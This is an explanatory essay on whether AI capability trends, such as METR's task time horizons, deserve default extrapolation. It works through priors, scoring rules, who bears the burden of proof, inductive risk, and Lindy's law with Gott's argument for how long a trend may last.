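# Extrapolating AI capability trends by default: should forecasters give rapid progress the benefit of the doubt?

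## The question and the terms needed to follow it

Extrapolating AI capability trends means measuring how fast AI systems have improved so far and projecting that pace into the future. Researchers, companies and governments do it because they want to know what AI will be able to do in one year or in five, and because nobody has a settled theory of why the systems keep improving or when they will stop. Some forecasters give rapid progress the benefit of the doubt, which means they assume that AI progress will continue at its measured pace unless there is a specific reason to expect otherwise. They ask anyone who predicts a slowdown to give that reason. Others object that a continuing trend is one hypothesis among many, and that there is no special reason to treat it as the neutral one.

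### A forecast for one year ahead

Forecasters might ask, for example, how long a task AI will be able to complete a year from now. The usual measure comes from METR, a small nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI models. AI researchers and Wall Street investors have become obsessed with its chart of results, according to The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* METR measures a task's length by how long it takes a skilled person. A model with a "time horizon" of five hours succeeds about half the time at tasks that take that person five hours.

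Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, made a forecast of this kind on January 14, 2026, for the end of that year, and revisited it a month later in Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again*. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had the longest horizon METR had measured by January, about five hours. Horizons had doubled a little less than twice a year from 2019 through 2025. At that rate, the longest horizon would reach somewhat under 20 hours by December. Recent doublings looked faster, though it was unclear whether they were, so Cotra raised the estimate to 24 hours.

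That number is extrapolated from a five-hour horizon and an assumed pace, not measured on Claude Opus 4.5, and people with the same data can disagree about the pace. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives a doubling time (how long the horizon takes to double) of about 196 days over the whole record, but about 131 days for models from 2023 onward. By May, Schubert's *The tables have turned on AI sceptics* (2026) was citing a doubling every three months. The arithmetic below starts from five hours.

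| Assumed pace over the next year | Horizon after 12 months |
|---|---|
| No further improvement | 5 hours |
| One doubling in the year | 10 hours |
| A doubling every 196 days | about 18 hours |
| A doubling every 131 days | about 35 hours |
| A doubling every 3 months | 80 hours |

The five-hour measurement is consistent with every row. The last three rows all continue "the trend", but they differ by a factor of more than four because each takes its pace from a different past period. Even the first row, which may look cautious, amounts to a prediction that progress stops today.

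In February METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for the next model, Claude Opus 4.6, with a very wide margin of error (5.3 to 66 hours). Cotra then raised her guess for the end of the year to more than 100 hours.

### What "benefit of the doubt" can mean

People who defend extrapolation by default may have any of three claims in mind.

The mildest claim is that the middle estimate should be that the trend continues. AI Futures Project's *Beyond the Last Horizon*, from the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, calls a nice straight line "a great place for a forecast to start". The METR researcher Joel Becker, writing as joelbkr in *Straight lines on graphs*, starts from the belief that AI improves at a similar rate in very different fields, though he does not think this is literally true. Evidence about a particular field can then move the estimate.

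A second claim is that anyone who predicts a slowdown must give reasons, and that until they do, others may keep expecting the trend to continue. Schubert applies this to AI companies' revenue, arguing that very long timelines would require revenue growth to slow dramatically and that those who predict this have the burden of proof. Some forecasters do give reasons, which may be wrong but which others can check. For example, *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a post on the forum LessWrong, predicts that progress on METR's measure will fall back to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) makes up a sizable share of spending on computing power.

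The third claim, about confidence, is that continuation is likely enough to build plans on, as well as being the best single guess. Someone can expect fast progress and still doubt this. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (November 2026), Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) puts a substantial chance on superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) arriving in 2027, but worries that some people now treat that as the baseline scenario. When progress is exponential, small changes in how fast it accelerates can move the dates a great deal.

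A person can accept the first claim and reject the third. Cotra did something close to this in January. Her median was 24 hours, but she put the 20th percentile at 15 hours and the 80th at 40, leaving a 40% chance that the answer would fall outside that range. Or suppose a forecaster gives 40% to the trend continuing and 15% each to a mild slowdown, a sharp slowdown, a complete stall and a speed-up. Continuation is then much more likely than any other single outcome, but there is still a 60% chance that the trend won't continue.

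The second claim is also separate from the other two. Someone might start every forecast from the straight line and still think that people who extend the line should explain what drives it. So each claim needs its own test. For example, a good record for one-year extrapolations would support the first claim without showing how confident forecasters should be about the next ten years.

### Measuring capability

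A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks used to score AI systems. METR's benchmark has more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can check whether each attempt succeeded. emptysqua.re's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* highlights one that takes a human specialist about eight hours, which is to speed up a Python program by making it run on a graphics processor. A capability trend is the change over time in the best performance that AI systems achieve on a measure like this.

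To calculate a time horizon, METR pays skilled people to attempt the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed, though it has to rely on estimates for some tasks. It then runs a model on each task several times and fits a curve to the results, with the chance of success falling as the human time rises. The 50% time horizon is the human time at which that curve crosses 50%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* cautions that a two-hour horizon does not mean the model works for two hours, since AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. It also cautions that the horizon does not represent two hours of an experienced employee's work, because the people METR timed started each task without prior context, much as a new hire or a freelancer would.

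The figure also depends heavily on the success rate required. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reported that the model had a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at a 50% success rate and only 27 minutes at 80%. The horizon also depends on the kind of work. In a January note on the limits of the measure, METR (2026) estimated that horizons for operating a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software.

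Benchmarks also saturate, which means that models solve nearly every task and the scores can no longer distinguish a strong model from a stronger one. METR's set had only 19 software engineering tasks longer than eight hours when Claude Opus 4.6 came out, and the model solved 14 of them at least some of the time. Since May 2026 METR has marked measurements above 16 hours on this set as unreliable.

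Now to the straight lines. If a quantity starts at H₀ and doubles every d months, then after t months it stands at

H = H₀ × 2^(t/d).

On an ordinary chart this curve looks flat for a long time and then shoots up. Forecasters therefore usually draw it on a logarithmic chart, where equal steps up the vertical axis multiply the value by the same amount, so 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 hours are evenly spaced. A horizon that doubles every six months rises one of these steps every six months, which makes a straight line. Its equation is log₂H = log₂H₀ + t/d, with slope 1/d, so a shorter doubling time gives a steeper line. A slowdown bends the line downward.

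It is less clear what a straight line shows about ability itself. Each degree Celsius is the same increase in temperature, but Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI has equal steps in that sense. The chart shows task lengths doubling at regular intervals, but it doesn't show whether the models improved by equal amounts with each doubling, and that question may have no answer.

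### Stating a forecast and scoring it

A prior is the probability someone gives a hypothesis before considering the evidence under discussion. It matters most when the evidence is thin. Suppose one person thinks there is a 70% chance that the trend is still intact, and another thinks the chance is 90%. A disappointing model then comes out, and both agree that such a result is twice as likely if progress has slowed as if it has not. By the rules of probability, the first person's estimate drops to 54% and the second's to 82%. Their disagreement did not narrow, even though they weighed the evidence in the same way, because they started with different priors.

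Priors often come from a reference class, the set of past cases to which a forecaster compares the new one. Continued rapid progress looks normal if AI belongs with computer chips, whose steady doubling lasted for decades, but much less normal if it belongs with software companies in their first years of very fast growth. AI resembles both in some respects, and the choice of class can determine the forecast before anyone looks at a chart of AI progress.

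Because of this uncertainty, a careful forecast is a spread of probabilities and not a single number. A question on Manifold, a site where people bet play money on future events, gives an example: *Best AI time horizon by August 2026, per METR?* The record when the question was new was 2 hours 17 minutes, from OpenAI's GPT-5. In December 2025 the bets implied these chances:

| Longest 50% time horizon | Probability |
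|---|---|
| Under 6 hours | 16% |
| 6 to 8 hours | 28% |
| 8 to 12 hours | 25% |
| 12 to 16 hours | 17% |
| 16 to 24 hours | 11% |
| 24 hours or more | 4% |

(The total is 101% because of rounding.) The market's description also gives the doubling time that each number of hours implies. Reaching 8 hours would take a doubling about every 7 months, and reaching 12 hours would take one about every 5.3 months. People were therefore betting on the pace of progress, and they disagreed about it.

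One test of whether such probabilities were good is calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. When a calibrated forecaster gives events a 70% chance, about 70% of them happen. Checking this takes many forecasts, and a forecaster can pass the test while telling people almost nothing.

In a hypothetical set of 100 yes-or-no questions about AI, 30 turn out "yes". One forecaster knows that about 30% of such questions turn out "yes" and gives every question a 30% chance. These forecasts are perfectly calibrated, but they don't help tell the questions apart. A second forecaster gives 20 of the questions a 90% chance, and 18 of them turn out "yes". The same forecaster gives the other 80 a 15% chance, and 12 of them turn out "yes". These forecasts are also perfectly calibrated, and they are far more useful because they separate the likely outcomes from the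 unlikely ones.

The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, picks up the difference. For each question, take the stated probability p, subtract the outcome o (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), and square the result. The score is the average over all N questions:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (p − o)².

Lower scores are better. Perfect foresight scores 0, and answering 50% to everything scores 0.25. In the example, the first forecaster scores 0.21 and the second 0.12, and the whole gap comes from the second forecaster's skill in sorting likely events from unlikely ones. Squaring the errors penalizes confident mistakes heavily. A forecaster who says 95% and is wrong scores about 0.90 on that question, while one who says 60% scores 0.36. Anyone who holds the third claim, that continuation deserves high confidence, will take a large penalty if the trend does not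 continue.

### The two sides

People who extrapolate by default accept that exponential growth ends. In Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, Scott Alexander grants that every exponential eventually flattens into a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve, but argues that we can't infer from this when it will flatten. He thinks anyone who claims to understand the process behind AI progress should produce a model of it, and anyone who admits to not understanding it should expect the trend to last about as long again as it already has, a rule of thumb known as Lindy's law. Becker argues from experience that people come to trust straight-line extrapolation after noticing that it predicts better than their own guesses. Schubert thinks scepticism was the cautious position when forecasts of human-level AI rested on hunches and long chains of argument. Now that trends in capability and revenue have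 been measured, Schubert argues, sceptics have to bet that those trends will break.

The other side denies that a trend is evidence about the future unless someone can say what causes it. Yarrow Bouchard, answering Schubert on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives the example of a car whose driver has just stepped on the accelerator. Extrapolating its speed would eventually put it past the speed of light, but nobody forecasts that because people know how cars work. On this view, someone who doesn't know why AI is improving has no grounds for favouring any one path, and critics call singling out the trend's continuation "privileging the hypothesis". A second objection concerns what the trend line measures. *Can we use past progress to extrapolate when we'll build smarter-than-human AI?*, published by If Anyone Builds It and written by people who regard such AI as a mortal danger, accepts that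 a steady line often holds for another year or two, but objects that nobody knows which levels on the graph correspond to which real-world abilities. Ramez Naam goes further in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, using data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally to argue that extrapolated benchmarks greatly overstate the length of real research tasks that AI can handle.

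## Who bears the burden of proof about rapid progress

A claim about the burden of proof is usually a claim about priors. When people tell a forecaster "you'd better have very good evidence for that", they mean that the forecast starts out so unlikely that ordinary evidence won't make it likely. Five years ago, this demand in the AI debate fell mostly on people who expected AI to transform the world within decades. Schubert and Scott Alexander now direct it at people who expect progress to slow or stop.

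### How "that's too wild" becomes a number

In *Forecasting transformative AI* (2021), Holden Karnofsky tried to work out how heavy the older burden of proof was. He was then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation whose staff had written several of the reports the essay draws on. He defined transformative AI as AI powerful enough to bring about a qualitatively different future, in particular by automating nearly all the human work that advances science and technology. He put the chance of it at more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two-thirds by 2100.

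Karnofsky's first reaction to forecasts like these was that they were too wild to accept without extremely good arguments. The essay suggests that such a reaction usually comes from a simple way of looking at the matter that makes the claim improbable. For example, when someone says their startup will be the next Google, the listener thinks of the huge number of startups that never became anything like Google, and gets a prior from that comparison. Good enough reasons to think this startup is different will then raise the estimate. Someone who finds a forecast "too wild" can therefore look for the comparison behind that reaction and check how low a prior it gives.

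One way to set a prior is to compare this century with all the others. Karnofsky had claimed a 15 to 30% chance that this century is the most important one in some sense. Humans have existed for 500 to 50,000 centuries, depending on who counts as human. If the future lasts about as long as the past, there will be 1,000 to 100,000 centuries in all, so the prior chance that this one is the most important is between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000. If civilisation lasts for billions of years, the prior falls below 1 in 10 million.

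Karnofsky answers that if humanity has billions of years ahead of it, people alive today are among the earliest humans, which makes it more plausible that their time matters unusually much. Karnofsky also finds it reasonable to give a 10% chance that humanity launches a stable, galaxy-wide civilisation within the next 100 centuries, or about 1 in 1,000 per century. That is still roughly a hundred times too low. To narrow the gap further, Karnofsky lists ways in which the present is already unusual, such as the world economy having grown more in the last two centuries than in all earlier history.

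The comparison with economic history is more awkward for Karnofsky, who considers it a good reason to doubt that transformative AI will arrive before about 2036. The world economy has grown by a few percent a year for over 200 years, and transformative AI might mean growth of 100% a year or more. If that were close, growth should already be speeding up, and in rich countries it was not. Over thousands of years, though, growth has mostly accelerated, and an Open Philanthropy model that extends this acceleration reaches explosive growth between 2043 and 2065. The model's author warned that it fits the industrial revolution poorly and that people should read the projection loosely. Whether extrapolation predicts steady or explosive growth therefore depends on whether it extends the last 200 years or the last 10,000.

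Karnofsky also concludes that over-optimism about AI between 1956 and 1973 is little reason to impose a massive burden of proof on careful estimates made today.

To account for the time and effort that people have already spent on AI without success, Karnofsky relies on a report by a colleague, Tom Davidson. Without looking at any details of AI research, Davidson put the chance of human-level AI at 8% by 2036, 13% by 2060 and 20% by 2100. Karnofsky says these figures are lower than his essay's own, "but not much lower", and infers that the burden of proof is not enormous.

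The size of the burden is the strength of the evidence needed to raise a starting probability to a higher one. Going from a 13% chance of transformative AI by 2060 (odds of 13 to 87) to a 50% chance (even odds) takes evidence that is about 7 times as likely to turn up if transformative AI is coming by then as if it isn't. Going from 20% to two-thirds by 2100 takes a factor of 8, which is the strength of a positive result from a medical test that detects 80% of cases and gives a false alarm for 10% of healthy people. Going from 1 in 1,000 to 15%, as in the argument about centuries, takes a factor of more than 170. So the burden is modest if Davidson's prior is the right place to start, and heavy if the count of centuries is.

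Karnofsky objects that the more general versions of the "too wild" argument would mislead the people for whom the question matters most. Some people will presumably live in the most important century, and a habit of thought that would reliably lead them to deny it is dangerous. This is a fair objection to people whom no realistic evidence would move, but it doesn't apply to someone who starts with a 1 in 1,000 chance that this century is the most important and then updates properly.

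### What 65 years without success show

In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, Davidson (2021) imagines a person who went into isolation in 1956, the year of the Dartmouth workshop usually considered the start of the field of AI. Each year this person learns only how much effort has gone into AI and whether anyone has built artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Davidson defines as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human and at no greater cost. Davidson asks what probability this person should give to AGI being built by 2036.

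Davidson starts from a rule that the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised for a puzzle about sunrises. Suppose all you know is that the sun has risen on each of N days. Laplace assumed that it rises each day with some fixed but unknown probability p, and that before the first day every value of p between 0 and 1 was equally likely. The chance of a sunrise tomorrow is then (N + 1)/(N + 2). This "rule of succession" amounts to adding two imaginary days to the record, one with a sunrise and one without.

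With AGI, the unbroken run is a run of failures. If p is the yearly chance of success, the chance of N failures in a row is (1 − p)^N, and averaging over all values of p gives

chance of success next year = ∫p(1 − p)^N dp / ∫(1 − p)^N dp = 1/(N + 2),

with both integrals running from 0 to 1. Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022) counts 65 failed years from 1956 to 2021, so the chance for the next year is 1/67, or about 1.5%. If that year fails too, the chance for the following year is 1/68, and so on. The chance of failing for 15 more years is

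66/67 × 67/68 × … × 80/81 = 66/81,

because each numerator cancels the denominator before it. The chance of at least one success is therefore 1 − 66/81, or about 18.5%. Davidson counts from a year earlier, with 64 failures and 16 years to go, and gets 20%.

Davidson's central estimate is lower, at 8%, mainly because the plain rule starts out too optimistic. With N = 0 the formula gives 1/2. Someone applying it in 1956 would have expected AGI within a year with 50% probability and within ten years with 91% probability, though ambitious research projects almost never succeed that fast. The ten-year probability also depends on an arbitrary choice of trial length. It is 83% with two-year trials and 99% with one-month trials. Sixty-five years of failure lower these estimates considerably, but not enough to remove the excess optimism at the start.

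Davidson therefore lets the forecaster choose the chance of success in the first year. If that chance is 1/K and the record still includes one imaginary success, the chance for the next year after n failures is 1/(K + n). Laplace's rule is the case K = 2. With K = 300 and the same 65 failures, the chance of success within 15 years is 1 − 364/379, or about 4%. Changing only the assumed chance for 1956, from 1/2 to 1/300, cuts the forecast by more than three quarters.

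The figure of 1/300 comes from comparisons with other projects. Davidson gives most weight to ambitious technologies that an established scientific field was trying to build. A cautious reading of their record suggests a 25% chance of success within a century, which corresponds to 1/300 for the first year, and an optimistic reading suggests 1/50. The rarity of technologies that transform work and society suggests a figure below 1/130. Data on how long notable mathematical conjectures stay open suggest about 1/170, but Davidson doubts that proving a theorem is much like building AGI. Davidson acknowledges that all these arguments are fairly weak and prefers a range of 1/1,000 to 1/100.

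Counting trials differently brings the estimate back up from 4% to 8%. A calendar year in which ten people work on AI shouldn't count the same as one in which ten thousand do. So Davidson also tries counting as a trial each 1% increase in the total years of work researchers have put in, and each 1% increase in the largest amount of computing power anyone has used to develop an AI system.

| How Davidson counts trials | Central chance of AGI by 2036 |
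|---|---|
| Calendar years, plain rule of succession | 20% |
| Calendar years, first-year chance of 1/300 | 4% |
| Growth in researchers' total work | 8% |
| Growth in computing power | 15% |
| The last three combined, with some weight on AGI being impossible | 8% |

The higher figures depend on extrapolation. AI research had been growing by about 11% a year, compared with about 4% for American research in general, and Davidson assumes this growth will continue. For computing power, the result depends on how much the largest training run will cost in 2036, and Davidson considers costs from $100 million to $100 billion. The method was meant to set aside the details of AI progress, but these figures rely on a trend continuing.

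Nuño Sempere, a forecaster, defended the plain rule in the comments on Davidson's *Report on Semi-informative Priors for AI timelines* (2021). He pointed out that the Dartmouth organisers really were very optimistic, since they proposed that ten people could make significant progress in two months. He also noted that after a few decades, the rule gives almost the same forecast whether the unit is days or years. Finally, he argued that Davidson may be counting the failures twice, because people know that AGI is "highly ambitious" partly from having failed to build it for 65 years.

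Davidson conceded that knowledge of those failures might have influenced the chosen range, which would make it too cautious. But Davidson also had a good argument against the plain rule, which can produce a lower forecast than a more pessimistic starting assumption would. Suppose that in 1956 someone gave a 20% chance to AGI being impossible and otherwise trusted Laplace's rule. The rule makes early success so likely that decades of failure would by now have convinced them that AGI was almost certainly impossible, and their forecast for 2036 would be 1.6%. If they had started with a first-year chance of 1/100, the failures would have surprised them much less, and their forecast would be 6.3%.

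In Davidson's framework, researchers' decades of failure to build AGI can lower the chance of it arriving by 2036 to around 5%. Davidson concludes that anyone who cites those failures to argue for a much lower chance must have believed from the outset that AGI would take hundreds or thousands of years, and has the burden of defending that belief.

The conclusion is sound within the method's limits, but the method excludes most of the evidence people now argue about. Davidson calculated that if AGI had still not arrived by the end of 2025, the central estimate would drop from 8% to 4.6%. It had not arrived, so someone following the method strictly would have grown more sceptical over the five years to the end of 2025, while METR's time horizons were doubling almost twice a year. Davidson accepts that how close AI is to AGI, and how fast it is approaching, may be the most important evidence.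 The method only provides a starting point for people who have not yet looked at that evidence.

### Turning the burden on the sceptics

The rule of succession works equally well for a run of successes, so it can shift the burden of proof onto those who doubt rapid progress. Someone who counts years without AGI will expect more of them, while someone who counts years of rapid improvement will expect the improvement to continue. Both assume that the past is a guide to the future, but they disagree about which past pattern to extrapolate.

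Scott Alexander, writing in Astral Codex Ten in May 2026, challenges people who say that AI will never reach some alarming level because all exponentials eventually flatten. He asks them either to produce a model of AI progress or to explain why they aren't applying Lindy's law to the number of years AI has been improving. He thinks anyone who offers a model should say how fast they expect data centres to grow and algorithms to improve. They should also know the existing models, such as the AI Futures Project's, and be able to say where those go wrong.

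People in other fields can produce such models. An epidemiologist who knows how fast a disease spreads and how many people are still susceptible can forecast when cases will level off. A good engineer could have worked out that ramjets reach their limit at about 3,500 km/h, and an economist could have predicted that no country would pay for anything faster. Forecasters have only some of this knowledge about AI. They know what data centres cost, as Alexander notes, but not why larger models keep getting better or whether that might stop.

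This is a strong reply to someone who relies only on the slogan about exponentials, but a weaker one to a more careful sceptic. Alexander places the burden on those who say that AI will *never* reach a given level, which is a very confident claim. Someone who thinks there is a 40% chance that progress slows sharply before 2030 is claiming much less and so has much less to prove. Alexander's recommended default also leaves plenty of room for this view, since by Alexander's calculation it gives a 22% chance that the trend ends within two years. People who are sure that progress will continue face the same choice between producing a model and accepting that uncertainty.

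In *The tables have turned on AI sceptics*, Stefan Schubert reaches a similar conclusion by appealing to caution. Schubert uses Ajeya Cotra's 2020 Bio Anchors report to show how much older forecasts depended on theory. The report compared the computing power available for AI with estimates of what the human brain uses. Its median date for transformative AI was around 2052, but the date moved by decades depending on whether one compared AI training to a human lifetime of learning or to the whole of evolution. METR's measurements and AI companies' revenue need far fewer such assumptions, so Schubert thinks a cautious person should now start from them.

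Schubert also considers contrary evidence from a Forecasting Research Institute survey, in which economists projected economic growth of only 3.5% a year by 2050, even assuming that AI would outperform top humans in research, coding and leadership by 2030. He gives this less weight than the trends because the economists may not have thought much about such a scenario. Kevin Kuruc, a commenter, doubted that, since the survey seemed to have selected economists who work on AI. He added that 3.5% might be twice what growth would otherwise be. Because the survey assumed rapid AI progress, it is evidence about AI's effect on the economy, not about how fast AI will improve.

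Yarrow Bouchard replied to Schubert that a chart of revenue can't show whether revenue will keep rising. Companies may be selling useful but limited tools, or there may be an investment bubble, and the same curve is consistent with either. Bouchard called extending the curve without knowing what drives it "mysticism" rather than empiricism. Bouchard also mentioned a spoof chart from *The Economist* that extrapolates the date of the first 14-bladed razor, and pointed out that nobody can make money by assuming that a share that has risen for three years will rise for three more.

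These examples support different conclusions. Nobody expects a 14-bladed razor because people know roughly how many blades are useful for shaving. That is a specific reason to expect the trend to end, and people who give trends the benefit of the doubt already make exceptions for such reasons. Investors bid up shares they expect to do well, so a past rise in a share price is little evidence of another. Benchmark scores have no such mechanism behind them. A trend can also be evidence before anyone can explain it, as the sunrise was for thousands of years. The AI trend has a much shorter record, though, and Bouchard is right that people would need an explanation to know how far to trust it beyond the next year or two.

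A forecast of slower growth can meet the burden of proof and still turn out wrong, as AI revenue shows. A commenter on Schubert's post, JoshYou, quoted a late-2025 analysis of OpenAI that used figures on fast-growing software companies. Once such a company earns more than $50 million, each doubling of revenue tends to cut its growth rate by a third to a half. That is a good enough reason to predict a slowdown to meet any reasonable burden of proof. Yet Anthropic's revenue, which had grown by about 800% in 2025, tripled in a single quarter of 2026. JoshYou didn't expect that pace to last either, and predicted that growth would slow within a few months but stay above 100% a year.

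### What to believe and what to prepare for

The burden discussed so far is evidential, meaning how much evidence someone needs before they should believe a forecast. There is also a practical burden, which is how much they need before they should act on it. People often confuse the two in arguments about AI, because the same people say both that rapid progress is likely and that being unprepared for it would be a disaster.

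Philosophers discuss the link between evidence and stakes as inductive risk, the risk of error in accepting or rejecting a hypothesis. The standard reference is Richard Rudner's *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953). No evidence ever proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough. Rudner argued that the strength required depends on how bad a mistake would be. Accepting that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxic ingredient should require much more evidence than accepting that a batch of belt buckles is free of defects. Since judging how bad a mistake would be is an ethical matter, Rudner concluded that scientists make value judgements as part of doing science.

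Jeffrey (1956) replied in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* that scientists should assign probabilities to hypotheses rather than accept or reject them, and that other people can then decide what to do. The hypothesis that a batch of polio vaccine is free of live virus doesn't specify what the vaccine is for. The same probability might be high enough for inoculating pet monkeys and too low for inoculating children, so there is no single level of evidence at which to accept the hypothesis.

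Jeffrey's rule for decisions is to multiply the value of each outcome by its probability and choose the action with the higher total. Suppose you think the ice on a lake is four times as likely to hold as to break, and that an afternoon's skating is as good as a soaking is bad. Then skating scores 4 − 1 = 3, staying on the bank scores 0, and you should skate. If the water is deep and falling in would be a hundred times worse, skating scores 4 − 100 = −96, and you should stay on the bank even though you still think the ice will probably hold.

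For precautions the calculation reduces to a short rule:

act if p × L > C,

where p is the probability of the event, L is the loss that the precaution would avoid if the event happened, and C is what the precaution costs. Dividing by L gives the threshold, p > C/L. Higher stakes lower the threshold and leave p where it was.

Suppose a government can spend $1 billion on defences against AI-assisted hacking. The defences would avoid $50 billion of damage if AI keeps improving at the pace measured so far, and would be useless if progress stalls. Their expected benefit exceeds their cost if the chance of continued progress is above 1/50, or 2%. A second, more ambitious programme costs $20 billion and would avoid another $50 billion of damage, so its threshold is 40%.

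| Probability that progress continues | Expected damage avoided by each programme | Spend $1 billion? | Spend $20 billion more? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $0.5 billion | No | No |
| 10% | $5 billion | Yes | No |
| 60% | $30 billion | Yes | Yes |

A sceptic at 10% and a believer at 60% should both back the cheaper programme, even if they never settle their argument about trends. The forecast matters for the expensive programme, where they will disagree. Whether to back a programme also depends on how well it works. If the cheaper one would prevent only a tenth of the damage it was meant to prevent, L falls to $5 billion and the threshold rises to 20%, so the sceptic should vote against it.

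High stakes can also count against betting on rapid progress. A pension fund might consider a data-centre investment that gains $20 million if progress continues and loses $80 million if it stalls. The investment is worth making only if the fund is more than 80% sure that progress will continue. A fund manager who puts the chance at 70% should therefore turn it down but, as a citizen, support both of the government's programmes. These choices are consistent because the fund loses if progress stalls, whereas the government loses if progress continues and it is unprepared.

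All of this favours Jeffrey's division of labour, at least for AI forecasts, which investors, regulators and voters use for different decisions. If a forecaster believes the chance is 30% but reports 50% to be on the safe side, a government that applies the rule to the $20 billion programme will spend the money, though at 30% it should not. The calculation counts the stakes twice, once in the forecaster's number and once in L.

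Keeping values out of the number entirely is harder. Rudner had foreseen Jeffrey's reply, and argued in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* that a scientist who reports a probability has accepted the hypothesis that this is the right probability. Douglas (2000), in *Inductive risk and values in science*, used studies of toxic chemicals called dioxins to argue that the consequences of error matter at the internal stages of research as well as in how people use the results. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, thinks that science advisers can't avoid such judgments for practical reasons, including the form in which they have to communicate their results. AI forecasters face similar choices. For example, METR's time horizons at 50% and 80% success can be hours apart for the same model. Someone worried about hackers, who can try again after failing,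 will care about the longer figure, while a hospital that needs reliable work will care about the shorter one. Whoever picks the headline number must decide which mistake would be worse. Forecasters can at least make the choice openly and publish both figures, as METR does.

Price (2023) argues in *Big Bang, Low Bar* that the more disastrous a possible failure is, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. When one kind of error is much worse than another, unequal burdens of proof are justified. In criminal courts, for example, the prosecution carries the heavier burden because convicting an innocent person is so bad. Price therefore thinks that people who want to dismiss catastrophic risks from AI should have to meet a much higher standard than people who want to take them seriously. *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021) likewise puts the burden on developers to show that their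 technology is safe, both when they release it and for as long as it operates.

Neither argument gives a reason to think that AI will improve quickly. Price explicitly takes no side on the risks themselves. A developer might have to prove that a system is safe, as a drug company does with a drug, even if everyone agreed that it was probably harmless. So a person who finds Price convincing should take more precautions but not change their forecast for next year.

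One objection to Price's principle is that if tiny probabilities count whenever the disaster is large enough, someone can demand any sacrifice by describing a terrible enough outcome. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging. Price grants that the worry is reasonable in general but denies that it applies to AI, because experts give AI disaster probabilities that are far from tiny. This reply is even stronger for rapid progress than for disaster. A planner who prepared only for the median of Cotra's January forecast would have ignored a one-in-five chance of time horizons above 40 hours, and within a month Cotra's best guess was far above 40 hours.

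## How long an unexplained trend can be expected to last

Scott Alexander recommends Lindy's law to people who have no model of AI progress. In his version, a trend that has lasted seven years has even odds of lasting seven more. Ord (2023), in *The Lindy Effect*, traces the name to a 1964 article about comedians at Lindy's, a New York delicatessen. The mathematician Benoît Mandelbrot turned the idea into a rule in 1982, writing that an author will on average go on to produce as much as they already have.

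### Gott's argument

The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott reached much the same rule while looking at the Berlin Wall on holiday in 1969, a story told in *A grim reckoning* (Gott, 1997). The wall was eight years old, and Gott knew little about East-West relations. But Gott had not come to see the wall go up or come down, so the visit fell at a random moment in its life and had a 50% chance of falling in the middle half. During that half, between a quarter and three quarters of the wall's life is over, so its remaining life is between three times and a third of its current age. Gott told a friend that the wall had a 50% chance of lasting between 2⅔ and 24 more years, and it came down 20 years later. Gott published the argument in *Nature* as *Implications of the Copernican principle for our future prospects* (1993). The title refers to Copernicus because the argument assumes that the observer's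 position in time is not special.

The general formula takes only a few steps. Suppose a trend has lasted T years so far and will last L years in all. If the present is a random moment in its life, the fraction T/L is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The trend lasts at least t more years if L is at least T + t, which is the same as saying that T/L is at most T/(T + t). A number that is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1 has a probability x of being below x, so

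chance of at least t more years = T/(T + t).

Alexander counts from 2019, the usual start date for the "scaling era", in which companies have improved models largely by making them bigger and training them with more computing power. The trend is therefore seven years old, and its chance of lasting two more years is 7/9, or 78%. The chance that it ends sooner is 22%, the figure Alexander reports. The same formula gives a 58% chance of five more years and a 41% chance of ten. Gott usually gives a 95% range for the remaining time, from 1/39 of the present age to 39 times the present age. For a seven-year-old trend, that is about two months to 273 years.

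Alexander writes that a process will "on average" last about as long again, but seven years is the median remaining lifespan. The mean is infinite, because the formula leaves a small chance of enormously long lifespans. If the remaining lifespan is capped at 100 years, the mean is about 19 years. With a cap of 1,000 years it is about 35, and it keeps growing as the cap rises.

Mandelbrot's rule instead sets the mean remaining life equal to the age, and Ord points out that the two rules can't both be true. Under Mandelbrot's rule, the chance that a trend of age T lasts at least t more years is (T/(T + t))². A seven-year-old trend then has a 40% chance of ending within two years, nearly double Alexander's figure, and only a 34% chance of lasting five more. So people who cite Lindy's law need to say which version they mean.

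### Choosing the start date

The formula's only input is the age of the trend, but people can reasonably disagree about that age. They might count from 2012, when deep learning (training neural networks with many layers) began to win image-recognition contests by wide margins, or from 2024, with the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer.

| Start of the trend | Age in 2026 | Ends within 2 years | Lasts 5 more years | Median time left | 95% range |
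|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012, deep learning | 14 years | 12.5% | 74% | 14 years | 4 months to 546 years |
| 2019, scaling | 7 years | 22% | 58% | 7 years | 2 months to 273 years |
| 2024, reasoning models | 2 years | 50% | 29% | 2 years | 19 days to 78 years |

The chance that the trend will end within two years is four times as high with the latest date as with the earliest. A forecaster who weights the dates equally gets a 28% chance that it will end within two years and a median remaining time of just under six years.

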